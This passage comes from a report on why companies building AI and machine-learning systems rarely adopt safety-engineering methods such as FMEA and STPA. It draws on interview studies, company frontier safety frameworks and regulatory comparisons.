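Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and asked what they thought of FMEA and STPA. The interviewer explained each method for about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes.

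The interviewees liked the structure that FMEA and STPA would bring to their work, which often relied on brainstorming. They thought FMEA gave them little help in analysing how people interact with a model. STPA covered this better, but some worried that its diagram of commands and feedback would oversimplify social relationships. They also questioned how either method would work for a language model with no single purpose.

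These are first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. Only two of the 30 were engineers, although engineers would have to do much of the analysis and make the resulting changes. The interviews show that people were interested in the methods, but not that they would use them or find more hazards with them. Martelaro and colleagues had earlier concluded from eight interviews that existing hazard analysis tools couldn't readily support machine learning.

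Ziosi and colleagues report that the safety frameworks of companies building the most capable AI models typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. The frameworks are less systematic in covering how people will use a model and what it will connect to. Aviation regulators, by comparison, set limits on harm. In the United States, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

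Dobbe's point about context applies when a company moves a coding model from an isolated computer to a hospital's live software. The model's abilities stay the same, but the move creates new possible losses and new unsafe control actions. Under a framework based only on ability, the company would have no reason to repeat its assessment.

Ziosi and colleagues published their review in February 2026, but it cites Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks from 2025, and either company may have changed its practice since. Companies may also do analyses they don't publish.

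Part of the difficulty is technical. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods such as HAZOP and FMEA can be hard to apply to general-purpose models, because engineers developed them for systems with clear boundaries. This is a weaker reason not to use them on a specific product built on such a model, such as the calendar agent, because its developers know its tools and purpose.

### Why adoption is slow

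Time is the most obvious barrier. Rismani and colleagues found that companies reward product teams for launching features, so a risk assessment can look like a delay. Some companies also let teams choose whether to have an ethical review. One manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Even when an assessor finds a problem, the team that could fix it may have other priorities.

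Google's workshops showed that lack of skill is also a barrier. The interviewees wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they invested in learning it. Someone therefore has to fund careful trials before the benefits are clear, and a company that expects to release a product next month has little reason to fund them.

Wang and Wagner (2018) argue that FMEA and fault trees fit poorly with agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles, because both methods need a detailed and stable design. They say STPA can start from a rough one. This helps teams that release often, but they still have to update the analysis. If an STPA takes four engineer-weeks and a company repeats it every month for ten products, it needs about ten engineers working full time. Good traceability would reduce this work.

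Legal pressure is also weak. California's law on advanced models doesn't require developers to use FMEA, STPA or any other particular method. Rismani and colleagues note that the car and medical device industries adopted safety engineering alongside regulatory and organisational changes. A legal duty would probably lead to more analyses, but the many missing safety cases for health software in England suggest that someone would also have to enforce it.
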